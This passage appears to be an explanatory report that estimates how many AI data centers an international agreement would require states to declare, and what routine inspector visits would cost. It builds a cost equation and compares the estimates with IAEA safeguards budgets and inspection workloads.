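# The cost and workload of routinely inspecting the world's AI data centers

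## What a routine inspection of an AI data center is and what makes up its cost

An AI data center is a building, or a group of buildings, full of the specialised computers on which companies train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Researchers studying how states might limit the most powerful AI systems have proposed agreements under which each state would report its AI data centers and inspectors would visit them regularly. Nobody has yet run such an inspectorate, so its cost, its staffing and the disruption to data center owners can only be estimated. The closest evidence comes from inspections in other fields. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear plants to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants, and a few other schemes have posted inspectors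 permanently at a single site.

### Inside an AI data center

The basic part of an AI data center is the AI accelerator, a chip such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU that is built for the calculations that train and run AI models. A server holds several accelerators, a rack (a metal cabinet about as tall as a person or a little taller) holds a stack of servers, and a hall holds rows of racks. Fast network links connect the racks so that thousands of accelerators can work on one model at once. Transformers, cooling equipment and usually backup generators stand around the halls. Operators call a group of these buildings a campus if they share a site and a power supply.

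Accelerators differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 accelerator, and a chip twice as fast counts as two. Operators more often give the size of a site in megawatts of electrical power. Nvidia rates an H100 at up to 700 watts. Assuming the rest of the server, the network and the cooling together use another 700 watts per H100, a 100-megawatt site can power about 70,000 H100s.

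That conversion soon becomes outdated. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) projected that a single training run in 2030 could use 5 gigawatts and tens of millions of H100-equivalents. That is at most 500 watts per H100-equivalent, less than an H100 itself draws, so the chips would have to be more efficient. An inspector who knows only a site's power supply can therefore estimate its computing capacity only roughly.

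### Why proposals call for visits

The case for visits starts from the fact that accelerators are physical chips that inspectors can locate and count, whereas an AI model is a file that anyone who has it can copy. For this reason, Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the University of Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, that states can control computing hardware more easily than data or algorithms. They add that satellites and spies reveal little detail about what another state's computers are calculating, so cooperation from the inspected state is a more promising way to find out.

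The most concrete description of the visits is in Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. In its procedure, each state reports the data centers that house its AI chips, identifies and counts the chips, and keeps a registry of their locations and owners. Inspectors then visit the reported sites and check that a random sample of the expected chips is present, using each chip's unique identifier. If chips could leave and return between visits, the inspectors also install cameras aimed at the chips and monitor the perimeter and gates.

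As a more technical alternative to physical inspection, a chip could prove its location by answering timed signals from servers around the world. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought this was at least two years away, mainly because a state that extracted a chip's secret key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. They rated physical inspection as highly feasible within a year. States that want an agreement before the technology is ready can use inspection visits instead, which require access and labor.

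Visits to data centers can verify only part of an agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checks on declared computing and checks for undeclared computing. The first kind tests whether a model was produced as claimed and has the required properties. The second looks for computing that could take place in a known data center or a hidden one. Inspecting known data centers can help with all of this except finding the hidden ones. For that, Scher and Thiergart would rely mostly on tracking chips from the factory onward, since a secret building may be easy to disguise. Routine visits therefore account for only part of the cost of verification, and they would achieve little if large numbers of chips never reached the registry.

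### Routine and challenge inspections

A declared site is a data center that a state has reported under an agreement and opened to inspection. A routine inspection is a visit to a declared site on a standing schedule or by random selection, without suspicion of a breach. A challenge inspection is a visit that someone requests because they suspect a breach, and an agreement might allow it at places no state has declared.

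An inspectorate can plan its routine visits a year ahead, group them by region and hire for a known workload. Challenge inspections come without warning and may never be needed, so most of their cost comes from keeping a team ready. The estimates discussed here are for routine visits.

The host of an inspection is the site's operator together with the state that escorts the inspectors. Hosts have secrets to protect, including customers' data and trained models. Agreements in other fields protect such secrets through managed access, a set of rules that lets inspectors check what they need while the operator covers or withholds what is secret. Negotiating this access on the spot can lengthen a visit. Stationing a resident inspector permanently at one site avoids repeated journeys but means paying a full year's salary for that site alone.

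As of December 2026, no treaty obliges a state to open its AI data centers to international inspectors. The accord that President Trump and six AI companies signed in September is voluntary (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Its next milestones are an external auditor for each company by December 31 and a review by a committee of each company's board by January 31, 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). The United States and China agreed in September to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026) and in November that humans should take part in any major military action involving AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). As reported, neither agreement provides for inspections.

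A broader agreement between the United States and China on governing AI does not seem close. Trump said at the Asia-Pacific summit in November that the United States opposes "globalist" regulation of AI, as Veja reported in *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. The experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought the two governments might manage to set up a system for notifying each other of incidents, but did not expect them to discuss comprehensive governance.

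### The cost equation

An inspectorate's yearly cost has a part that grows with the number of visits and a part that exists whether or not anybody travels:

**yearly cost = (N × v × d × c) + T + E + H**

The product in brackets is the cost of the inspectors' labor. The table defines each term and gives it a value for a small example. The values are round numbers invented only to show the arithmetic.

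| Term | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Declared sites | 100 |
| v | Visits per site per year, averaged over all declared sites | 2 |
| d | Inspector-days per visit | 20 |
| c | Cost of one inspector-day | $2,500 |
| T | Travel: fares, hotels, daily allowances | $3 million |
| E | Equipment: instruments, seals, cameras and their upkeep, with each purchase spread over its working life | $2 million |
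| H | Headquarters: planning, analysis of results, training, legal work, computing, offices | $10 million |

An inspector-day is one inspector working at a site for one day, so a team of five working for four days uses 20 inspector-days. The IAEA publishes a different measure, the calendar-day in the field, which covers the time its inspectors spend away on verification, so anyone using IAEA figures has to convert them first.

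An inspector-day costs much more than a day's pay because it also covers the inspector's time away from sites. Suppose an inspector costs $200,000 a year in salary and benefits and works at sites on 80 days of that year, with the rest going to travel, preparation, reports, training and leave. Each inspector-day then costs $2,500. With 160 days at sites, it would cost half as much. The cost of an inspector-day, c, therefore already includes travel time, while T covers fares and hotels, so an estimate that also includes travel days in T counts them twice.

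With these numbers, the inspectorate makes 200 visits a year, which take 4,000 inspector-days. That work requires 50 inspectors and costs $10 million in labor. If each inspector's trip costs $3,000, the 1,000 trips cost $3 million, and equipment and headquarters bring the total to $25 million.

The average cost of an inspection is the whole verification budget divided by the number of inspections, here $125,000. The marginal cost is the added cost of one more inspection, which is $65,000 for 20 inspector-days and five trips. If inspectors already on the payroll have idle days, the marginal cost is only the $15,000 for the trips. Critics and supporters of an agreement could correctly quote different figures for the same inspectorate, so any quoted "cost per inspection" needs to be labeled average or marginal.

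The gap widens when visits are rare. Suppose the inspectorate picks 25 of the 100 sites at random each year and visits each once, so that v falls from 2 to 0.25. Labor drops to $1.25 million and travel to $375,000. If equipment and headquarters costs stay the same, the total is still about $13.6 million. The inspectorate makes one-eighth as many visits for a little over half the money, and the average cost per visit rises to $545,000.

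The coverage rate is the share of declared sites that inspectors visit at least once in a year. It is 25 percent under the random scheme. The coverage rate differs from v whenever some sites receive repeat visits. For example, 30 visits spread over 20 of the 100 sites give a v of 0.3 and a coverage rate of 20 percent. The cost follows from v, but a cheating operator's chance of meeting an inspector also depends on the coverage rate and on whether the operator can predict which sites will be chosen.

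The equation leaves out the host's costs. In the invented example, ten employees of the operator and the state might each spend four days on a visit, at $1,000 a day. That comes to $40,000 per visit and $8 million a year for 200 visits, not counting losses from idle computers. The inspectorate doesn't pay these costs, so it can reduce its own spending by shifting work to the host, for instance by requiring the operator to prepare the inventory. A combined total for the inspectorate and the host would hide this shift.

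### What the AI literature says about workload

Using the equation requires values for d, c and the other variables, but the literature on AI agreements mostly addresses whether verification could work and how soon. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of their mechanisms and estimate how long each would take to be ready, with less than a year for inspecting data centers and less than two for joint monitoring of the gates. Harack and colleagues sort agreements by whether states could verify them today or after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues did judge each mechanism on cost, along with effectiveness, false alarms, confidentiality, security and speed of setup. But inspector-days can't be calculated from years of preparation, and no AI inspectorate is operating yet, so there are no payrolls or visit logs to consult. An estimate has to start with data from the nuclear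 and chemical agencies and adjust for how AI data centers differ from the sites those agencies inspect.

The literature does describe the inspectors' tasks, which vary a great deal with the rule being checked. Counting a sample of chips is one of the lighter tasks. One of Scher and Thiergart's more promising ideas would limit the network connections between small groups of chips (128, for example), so that each group could answer users' queries but could not take part efficiently in a large training run. Inspectors would then have to examine network equipment as well as chips. Another idea would have an inspector read the operator's code while measuring the chips' power draw, to create a baseline for later remote readings. That inspector would need programming skills and access to material the operator guards closely, and the visit would presumably take longer.

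Baker and colleagues list six layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance alone:

- security features inside the chips
- taps on the network between chips
- sensors that record measurements such as power use
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

Several of the layers would require work on site, although site visits are not a layer themselves. Someone has to install the taps and sensors, and someone should later check them for tampering. Harack and colleagues likewise describe a scheme that needs purpose-built verification hardware in the data centers, plus a separate data center that all parties trust. In the equation, such devices would raise E but might lower v or d. It is not yet known whether this would save money, because much of the hardware does not exist.

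Belfield's proposal for an international AI agency, modelled on the IAEA, has five phases. The first is joint testing of models, and the last is trial audits of data centers, in which auditors would confirm that monitoring features on the chips are intact. For domestic regulation, he expects compliance to cost a small fraction of what developers spend anyway. That is plausible for companies that spend billions on a training run, but we can infer little from it about an inspectorate's budget.

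Scher and Thiergart cite Baker (2023) on nuclear weapons treaties as a precedent for shared monitoring, and Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) on finding data centers by satellite.

The sharpest disagreement affecting cost is over how small a data center must be for inspectors to ignore it. This threshold determines N, the number of data centers to inspect, and the total labor cost is proportional to N. Baker and colleagues consider only computing that involves thousands of high-end chips or more, and remark that a threshold of hundreds of thousands might be practical. Scher and Thiergart would also like to exclude small sites, explicitly to save on verification, but they warn that clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a forbidden training run over long-distance links. They therefore propose moving chips into fewer buildings, regardless of who owns them. Harack and colleagues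 make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that such distributed training will work with little loss, in which case small data centers need governing too.

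## How many data centers would have to be declared

The number of declared sites, N in the cost equation, depends mainly on the threshold. Only two known data centers have a gigawatt or more of computers, so inspectors would travel very little under an agreement limited to sites of that size. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, sets the threshold at 16 H100-equivalents, which perhaps 15,000 sites worldwide exceed. Public lists of AI data centers are fairly good for the largest sites and poor for small ones, so the counts become less certain as the threshold falls.

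### What the public lists cover

The most detailed list, from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks the growth of AI, contains 99 AI data centers. They have a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, which is the power available to the computers alone. Cooling and other equipment bring the total to 20.4 gigawatts. A treaty with a threshold in megawatts would have to specify whether the threshold applies to IT power or total power. The megawatt figures below are IT power.

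According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, staff look for sites in news reports, permits and satellite images, then count the cooling units outside each building. The number and size of the fans indicate how much heat the site can shed, and so how much electricity its computers can use. Where staff know the type and number of chips, they calculate the power from those instead, which is more reliable. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) reports that the estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time.

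To measure coverage, Epoch AI compares the computing capacity at its listed sites with a separate estimate of all the AI chips sold. On December 3, 2026, the listed sites held 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. In November 2025, the list had 13 large American sites with about 15 percent of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

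Epoch AI's list deliberately leaves out most small sites. It generally includes American data centers only if they are expected to reach about 100 megawatts, though it includes smaller ones abroad. The list also includes some sites still under construction, so fewer than 99 may be running.

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page describes a second dataset, which covers more than 500 clusters, or groups of chips networked to work together. The researchers compiled it mostly from scientific papers, news articles and existing lists of supercomputers, according to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters*. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology website, reports that it covers only 10 to 20 percent of global cluster performance. The dataset also goes back to 2010, so some of its machines are old. These limits make it more useful for comparing countries than for counting today's sites.

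Power can be converted into H100-equivalents using totals from Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's site-by-site data. For September 2026, it gives 13.9 million H100-equivalents and 13.3 gigawatts, or about 1,050 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power. A site with actual H100s would have fewer per megawatt, because newer chips do more calculations per watt.

### What counts as one site

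Epoch AI counts a group of buildings as one data center if they are near each other (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 kilometers apart) and have the same hardware owner or facility operator. A treaty with a different definition could produce a very different count from the same buildings.

The number of declarations would depend on whether a treaty counted buildings or campuses. Epoch AI estimates that each building at OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, can draw 147 megawatts, including cooling. At that size, the campus's 824 megawatts of IT power would fill seven or eight buildings. A treaty that counted buildings would list Abilene seven or eight times under a low threshold, and not at all under a one-gigawatt threshold. An operator could then avoid declaring a huge campus by dividing it into enough buildings.

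When a data center is in rented space, the rules would have to specify whether the landlord, the owner of the chips or their user declares it. In Atlanta, SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has 11,000 H100s and about 1,400 older chips in part of a building that it shares with other tenants, according to Globaia. The landlord controls the doors and the cooling, and SpaceXAI owns the chips. The other tenants have nothing to do with the chips but may have secrets in the same building. The owner and user of the chips may also be different companies. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the Colossus 1 data center and Anthropic as its user. Such arrangements are often secret, so a registry organised by user would be hard to check from outside.

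A single cluster can also span several sites. Scher and Thiergart note that Google trained its Gemini 1 and 1.5 models across multiple data centers. They warn that small sites could train a model jointly, for example 20 data centers with 5,000 H100s each, and they think a state could easily afford this even if it cost 30 percent more. With a threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents per site, none of the 20 would appear in the registry. A treaty could count linked sites together, but inspectors would still have 20 sites to visit.

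Government and military data centers are hard to count and politically difficult to inspect. A duty to report every medium-sized data center would cover buildings that run classified government networks, where a state may refuse inspectors. Epoch AI works mainly from public sources, so its list is unlikely to include secret sites. Exempting government and military sites would lower N and the inspectorate's costs, but it would also give states a place to hide chips.

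### One gigawatt and 100 megawatts

The two sites above one gigawatt are SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1,246 megawatts, and Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, at 1,037 megawatts. Epoch AI ranks Abilene third. In Epoch's November ranking, Colossus 2 was still at 946 megawatts, so only New Carlisle qualified. Abilene would probably qualify too if the threshold counted power used for cooling. A count of one to three is reasonable for now, but planned construction would raise it to at least five by 2028.

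Roughly 45 of the listed sites are above 100 megawatts, an estimate derived from the published totals. The five largest sites have 4.4 gigawatts between them, which leaves an average of 120 megawatts for the other 94. If size falls smoothly with rank from the 636 megawatts of the fifth-largest site, it can be approximated by 636 × (5/r)^0.87, where r is the rank. This formula gives the right total for all 99 sites and falls to 100 megawatts at about rank 42. If a quarter of the listed sites have no working computers yet, the others must be larger on average, and the count rises to about 50.

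With a threshold in megawatts, data centers with older chips would have to be declared at a lower computing capacity than those with newer chips. According to Globaia, Alibaba's data center in Zhangbei, China, has 169 megawatts and about 32,000 H100-equivalents. CoreWeave's site in Dalton, Georgia, has almost the same computing capacity on 28 megawatts, because its chips are far more efficient. If the threshold were 100 megawatts, China would have to declare Zhangbei, but the United States would not have to declare Dalton. A threshold in H100-equivalents avoids this problem, but nobody can check it from a satellite image without guessing which chips are inside.

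### 10,000 H100-equivalents and five megawatts

At the average efficiency of the listed sites, 10,000 H100-equivalents need about 9.5 megawatts. The Atlanta site, one of the smallest on the list, has 11,470 H100-equivalents, so it is reasonable to treat all 99 listed sites as above the 10,000 threshold once they are running. But the list probably omits most of the sites that would qualify.

Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centers as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about data centers of 1,000, and they expect finding them to become quite difficult below 100. So 10,000 is roughly the lowest threshold at which other states could check a declaration without much help from the state that made it.

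Five megawatts can power about 5,000 H100-equivalents with current chips. If the rule covers every data center of that size, whatever it contains, many more would have to be declared. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that such sites number in the hundreds or thousands, and that most have no AI chips. They cited an estimate of about 500 data centers above 10 megawatts in 2023. The research firm SemiAnalysis now tracks 5,000 facilities of various kinds, according to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026). The number of data centers above five megawatts is therefore roughly between 500 and 5,000.

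Scher and Thiergart supported their remark with a 2024 Goldman Sachs figure that attributed more than 80 percent of data center power use to work other than AI. That is almost certainly too high now. Power capacity at the sites in Globaia's data rose almost fivefold between November 2024 and September 2026. If AI's power use started at 20 percent of the total and grew that much everywhere, while all other use stayed the same, the non-AI share would now be about 45 percent. But Epoch AI favors new sites, which exaggerates the growth. With a threefold rise, the non-AI share would be 57 percent. A rough guess for the current share is about half.

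Ordinary data centers use a falling share of power, but they still outnumber those with AI chips because they are smaller and AI computing is concentrated in very large sites. If inspectors visited every building above five megawatts, many visits would only confirm that there were no AI chips to count. A rule that applied only to sites with AI chips would avoid these visits, provided that someone could check the claim that a building had none.

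### The limit of 16 H100-equivalents

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues applies to any "covered chip cluster". This is a set of AI chips, or a networked cluster, whose total computing capacity or accelerator memory exceeds that of 16 H100s. In numbers, the limits are 15,824 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision and 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Chips form a networked cluster if they meet any one of these conditions:

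- they are in the same physical location
- the connections between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total
- a network lets them perform workloads together

Three ordinary servers in the same building, with eight H100s each, would exceed the limit, as would a single rack of Nvidia's newer GB200 system. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which few individuals would spend, but a university department or a medium-sized company might.

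The limit is based on how much training the draft would allow. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed need about a week for 10²² operations, above which the draft would require monitoring of a training run. They need about two years for 10²⁴, above which the draft would ban the run. People could therefore reach the monitored level on undeclared chips, but reaching the banned level would be impractical. Scher and colleagues present their numbers as best guesses and say the limit might have to fall to eight H100s.

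There could be fewer sites to inspect than clusters to find, because the draft gives states 120 days to move covered clusters into declared facilities. Its technical body could order further consolidation if there were still too many places to monitor. Large data centers could stay where they are, while owners of small clusters might have to send their chips elsewhere and use them remotely. The number of clusters therefore determines the work of the initial search, but the cost of routine inspections depends on how many facilities are left after consolidation.

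### How concentrated the capacity is

The five largest sites together have 4.85 million H100-equivalents. At 1,050 H100-equivalents per megawatt, all 99 listed sites have about 16.5 million. Since the list covers 46 percent of the world total, that total would be roughly 36 million, and the five largest sites would hold about 14 percent of it.

For longer lists, the formula that relates size to rank assigns about 58 percent of the listed capacity to the largest 20 sites and a little over 80 percent to the largest 50. That is about 27 percent and 38 percent of the world total. The uncertainty in Epoch AI's coverage alone widens these estimates to 17 to 46 percent for the top 20 and about 25 to 66 percent for the top 50. If the coverage estimate is right, the world's 100 largest sites hold at least 46 percent of the total, because they must hold at least as much as the 99 on the list.

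Ownership is more concentrated than location. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held around 71 percent of global AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. An inspectorate could arrange much of its access and paperwork with these five companies, even if their chips were in hundreds of buildings.

Most of the capacity is also in the United States, which had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters in May 2025, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026). Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography*, which maps 482 clusters from Epoch AI's data, gives the United States 77.6 percent of computing performance and China 10.8 percent. Both estimates depend on what owners and governments make public, which varies between countries. China's known sites are much smaller than the largest American ones.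 Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, for example, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers combined appeared to have less computing power than New Carlisle. They knew of no major operating site in Australia, Italy or South Korea, although a site in Melbourne with 18,400 Nvidia chips has probably opened since. With a high threshold, inspectors would work mostly in the United States. A lower threshold would add many countries with only a few sites each, which would raise the travel cost per visit.

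### Low, middle and high counts

Epoch AI's list is missing 54 percent of capacity. If the missing sites are as efficient as the listed ones, they total about 18.4 gigawatts. The table divides this among four sizes of site. The shares and average sizes are assumptions, chosen to reflect that Epoch AI is more likely to miss small sites than large ones. The smallest group averages 200 H100-equivalents, about the capacity of one modern rack.

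| Size of unlisted site | Assumed share of missing capacity | Assumed average size | Resulting number of sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 100 MW | 25% | 200 MW | 23 |
| 10,000 H100-equivalents to 100 MW | 50% | 30 MW | 310 |
| 5 MW to 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10% | 7 MW | 260 |
| 16 H100-equivalents to 5 MW | 15% | 200 H100-equivalents | 14,500 |

Adding the listed sites gives the middle counts in the final table. For most rows, the low and high counts come from repeating the calculation with coverage of 79 and 30 percent, the ends of Epoch AI's interval. The true uncertainty is wider because the assumed sizes may be wrong. If sites in the second group averaged 60 megawatts instead of 30, for example, the middle count for 10,000 H100-equivalents would fall from 430 to about 275. If the smallest clusters averaged 100 H100-equivalents, the counts in the last row would nearly double.

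On these assumptions, clusters below five megawatts make up about 95 percent of the sites above the 16-chip limit but hold only 8 percent of the world's computing capacity. Inspecting each one on site would be a poor use of inspectors. If states moved all those chips into existing larger AI data centers, the middle estimate of sites to declare would fall from 15,000 to about 700.

| Threshold | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
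|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | 1 | 2 | 3 | Epoch AI's site estimates and their margin of error |
| 100 MW | 50 | 70 | 90 | About 45 listed sites, plus assumed unlisted sites |
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 175 | 430 | 750 | 99 listed sites, plus assumed unlisted sites |
| 5 MW, sites with AI chips | 235 | 700 | 1,300 | 99 listed sites, plus assumed unlisted sites |
| 5 MW, all data centers | 500 | 1,600 | 5,000 | Low: 2023 count above 10 MW; high: SemiAnalysis's total; middle: assumed |
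| More than 16 H100-equivalents, before consolidation | 3,500 | 15,000 | 30,000 | Mostly assumed |

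## Nuclear safeguards: what the IAEA spends and does each year

The IAEA has a permanent inspectorate of roughly the size an AI agreement might need. In 2023 it was responsible for 1,367 nuclear facilities and other locations, close to the high estimate of 1,300 AI data centers above five megawatts. According to the IAEA's summary of that year, the regular budget for this work was €162 million, and inspectors spent 14,302 calendar-days in the field. That is about €11,300 per day in the field, but more than half of the money pays for work done away from the sites.

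### What inspectors do at a nuclear site

The IAEA's checks on nuclear material are called safeguards. A state with a safeguards agreement reports how much material it has and where, and the operator of each plant keeps detailed records. On a routine inspection, inspectors compare the operator's records with the state's reports. They count fuel assemblies or containers, read the identification numbers, and measure the radiation from some of the items without opening them. At plants that process powders, liquids or gases, they also take samples for laboratory analysis.

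Inspectors leave seals and cameras in place so that they don't have to repeat most of this work on every visit. A seal on a container shows whether anyone has opened it, and a camera above a storage pool records whether anything has moved. If the seals are intact and the recordings show nothing unexpected, inspectors can skip many of the measurements. In 2023 the agency verified 26,000 seals, maintained 1,376 cameras and received data remotely from 165 facilities. Seals on server racks could also save work at a data center, but technicians would break them whenever they opened a rack to replace a failed part.

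The agency keeps trying to shorten these tasks. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes a newer seal that inspectors can check on the spot, so fewer seals need to be sent to headquarters in Vienna. It also describes image-recognition software, authorized at seven Canadian facilities, that substantially cuts the time inspectors spend reviewing camera recordings.

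The IAEA's statistics cover "in-field verification activities", which include routine inspections, checks that a plant still matches its declared design, and visits under a right called complementary access. Inspectors use complementary access to look for undeclared material or activities. It accounted for 183 of the 3,011 activities in 2018, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*.

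### Cost per day, per activity and per location

The table combines the 2023 figures with those in the IAEA summaries for 2021 and 2022. Member states' yearly dues fund the regular budget, and voluntary contributions are additional. The last two rows divide the regular budget by the workload for the same year, since unit costs are only meaningful if the years match.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
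| Regular safeguards budget | €147 million | €152 million | €162 million |
| Voluntary money | €23 million | €26 million | €28 million |
| Safeguards staff | 873 | 858 | 848 |
| Calendar-days in the field | 14,649 | 14,066 | 14,302 |
| Verification activities | 3,042 | 2,975 | 3,136 |
| Cost per calendar-day | €10,000 | €10,800 | €11,300 |
| Cost per activity | €48,300 | €51,100 | €51,700 |

The 2023 regular budget also comes to €118,500 per location. Including voluntary contributions raises the 2023 costs to about €13,300 per calendar-day, €60,600 per activity and €139,000 per location. Dividing the 2026 budget by rounded workload figures from 2023 and 2024 would give results 8 to 11 percent higher than the regular-budget figures for 2023. The workload barely changed in 2024, when the IAEA reported more than 3,000 activities at more than 1,300 locations.

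An average activity in 2023 took 4.6 calendar-days, which could mean two inspectors away for a little over two days each. A large AI campus might need a bigger team for longer, so the cost per day is a better guide to data center inspections than the cost per activity. The cost per location is the least useful, because the 1,367 locations range from large plants to places with very little nuclear material. These figures also don't show what share of locations were visited. Dividing activities by locations gives an average of 2.3 visits per location, but some locations receive many visits in a year and others may receive none.

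### From calendar-days to inspector-days

The IAEA's budget and calendar-days are published figures, but converting calendar-days to inspector-days requires a guess at how much of the time away goes to travel and rest. If we guess that inspectors have access to a facility on two-thirds of their days away, the 14,302 calendar-days contain about 9,500 inspector-days, and each costs about €17,000 from the regular budget. The cost per inspector-day is about €14,200 if the true share is 80 percent, and about €22,700 if it is half.

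At the 2023 average exchange rate of about $1.08 to the euro, €17,000 is a little over $18,000. The invented inspectorate used earlier to explain the cost equation spent $25 million on 4,000 inspector-days, or $6,250 per day. The IAEA's full cost per day is nearly three times as high.

One reason is that IAEA inspectors spend a fairly small part of the year in the field. About 280 inspectors spent more than 14,600 days there in 2021, an average of 52 days each, according to the IAEA's *A day in the life of a nuclear safeguards inspector*. An IAEA brochure gives a similar count of more than 275 inspectors. The heise online headline *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* gives a higher count, which may reflect a different year or a broader definition. With that many inspectors, the 2023 workload would average 41 days each.

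The hypothetical inspectorate needed only 50 inspectors because each worked at sites for 80 days a year. If each instead spent 52 calendar days a year in the field, as IAEA inspectors do, and had access to sites on two-thirds of those days, it would need about 115. The IAEA has about three safeguards employees for every inspector, and at that ratio the total staff would be roughly 360.

AI inspectors might be able to spend more of their time on site than IAEA inspectors, whose divisions also evaluate each state's nuclear program, plan the year's visits and write up the results. An agency that only counted chips could skip some of that work, although someone would still have to decide which sites to visit and follow up discrepancies.

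Staff do not carry out inspections on every day they spend away. In 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the agency recorded 2,136 days that staff spent quarantined in the countries they were visiting, and in 2022 it recorded 271.

### Where the money goes

The IAEA's 2026 budget allots €171.4 million to nuclear verification, out of an operational budget of €436.1 million for the whole agency. The verification figure, which excludes major capital investments, is divided as follows.

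| Part of the verification budget | 2026 budget | Share, rounded |
|---|---|---|
| Three divisions that carry out inspections | €68.6 million | 40% |
| Instruments, including cameras and seals | €25.0 million | 15% |
| Information technology | €18.2 million | 11% |
| Information analysis | €14.4 million | 8% |
| Services shared with the rest of the agency | €13.5 million | 8% |
| Laboratories | €12.6 million | 7% |
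| Planning, inspection methods and training | €9.5 million | 6% |
| Management, special projects and other verification | €9.6 million | 6% |

In the cost equation, the inspection divisions roughly correspond to labor and travel, and the instruments to equipment. The remaining €77.8 million, or 45 percent, is closest to headquarters costs. A budget that covered only labor and travel would therefore leave out more than half of what the IAEA spends.

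If the inspection divisions took the same 40 percent of the budget in 2023, they cost about €4,500 per calendar-day, or €6,800 per inspector-day with the two-thirds assumption. For a few additional visits, €6,800 is a better estimate of the cost per inspector-day than the €17,000 average. It is probably still too high, because the divisions' budgets include headquarters work that would not grow with each visit.

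In 2026 the IAEA plans to spend €22.2 million on providing and servicing cameras, seals, radiation detectors and other instruments, and €2.8 million on developing new ones. A data center inspectorate could do without the radiation detectors and most of the laboratory work, which for the IAEA includes running a network of 26 qualified laboratories. It would probably need to spend more on computer security than the €2.1 million the IAEA allots within its safeguards IT budget, because its files would describe the world's most valuable computing sites.

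Some of the cost comes years before the first routine inspection. Japan expects to finish the main building of J-MOX, a new plant for plutonium-bearing fuel, in March 2028. The IAEA has budgeted €0.8 million in 2026 to develop the inspection method and equipment for it. The draft method relies heavily on unattended instruments that send out their data, which are easier to plan for while a plant is under construction. The same would be true of data centers, many of which are still being built.

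Besides its headquarters in Vienna, the agency has regional safeguards offices in Tokyo and Toronto. Inspectors there are close to the many nuclear facilities in Japan and Canada and don't have to fly from Europe for each visit. The agency wants to strengthen these offices so that inspections can continue during large emergencies. An AI inspectorate would have good reason to put an office in the United States, where most of its work would be.

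### A few states take much of the effort

In 2023, the IAEA had safeguards agreements in force with 190 states, but 100 of them had small quantities protocols, which simplify the rules for states with little or no nuclear material. The IAEA does most of its inspection work in the other 90.

Iran accounts for €10.5 million of the 2026 budget, or 15 percent of the money for the inspection divisions. India, Israel and Pakistan, where the agency inspects only specified items and facilities, account for another €3.5 million. The average cost per state is therefore a poor guide to the cost of inspecting any particular state.

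Iran also shows that an inspectorate's spending may not fall when visits stop. The agency told its Board of Governors in June 2026 that it had halted all field verification there in February (IAEA 2026). It still has to pay the inspectors assigned to Iran and keep people ready in case access resumes. If a state withdrew from an AI agreement or shut inspectors out, the cost per completed inspection would rise in the same way.

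The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as nuclear-weapon states, and they accept inspections only at facilities they choose to offer. The IAEA's regular budget for inspecting all five is €1.5 million, about 2 percent of the money for its inspection divisions. Another €1.4 million of planned work in these countries has no regular funding.

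The largest difference between the IAEA's work and inspections of AI data centers is which countries are inspected. Nearly all of the IAEA's effort goes to states without recognized nuclear weapons programs, while an AI inspectorate would work mainly in the United States and China, the two largest AI powers. The IAEA's experience is therefore useful for estimating the cost per day of inspections, but of little use for predicting how much access those two countries would grant.

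### The treaty limit on routine inspections

INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's 1972 model for comprehensive safeguards agreements, limits how much inspection a state must accept each year. These agreements cover all of a state's nuclear material. Paragraph 80 sets the maximums in man-years of inspection. Paragraph 109 defines a man-year as 300 man-days, and a man-day, or inspector-day, as a day on which one inspector has access to a facility for up to eight hours.

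The maximums depend on the type of facility:

- **Reactors and sealed stores:** one-sixth of a man-year for each facility.
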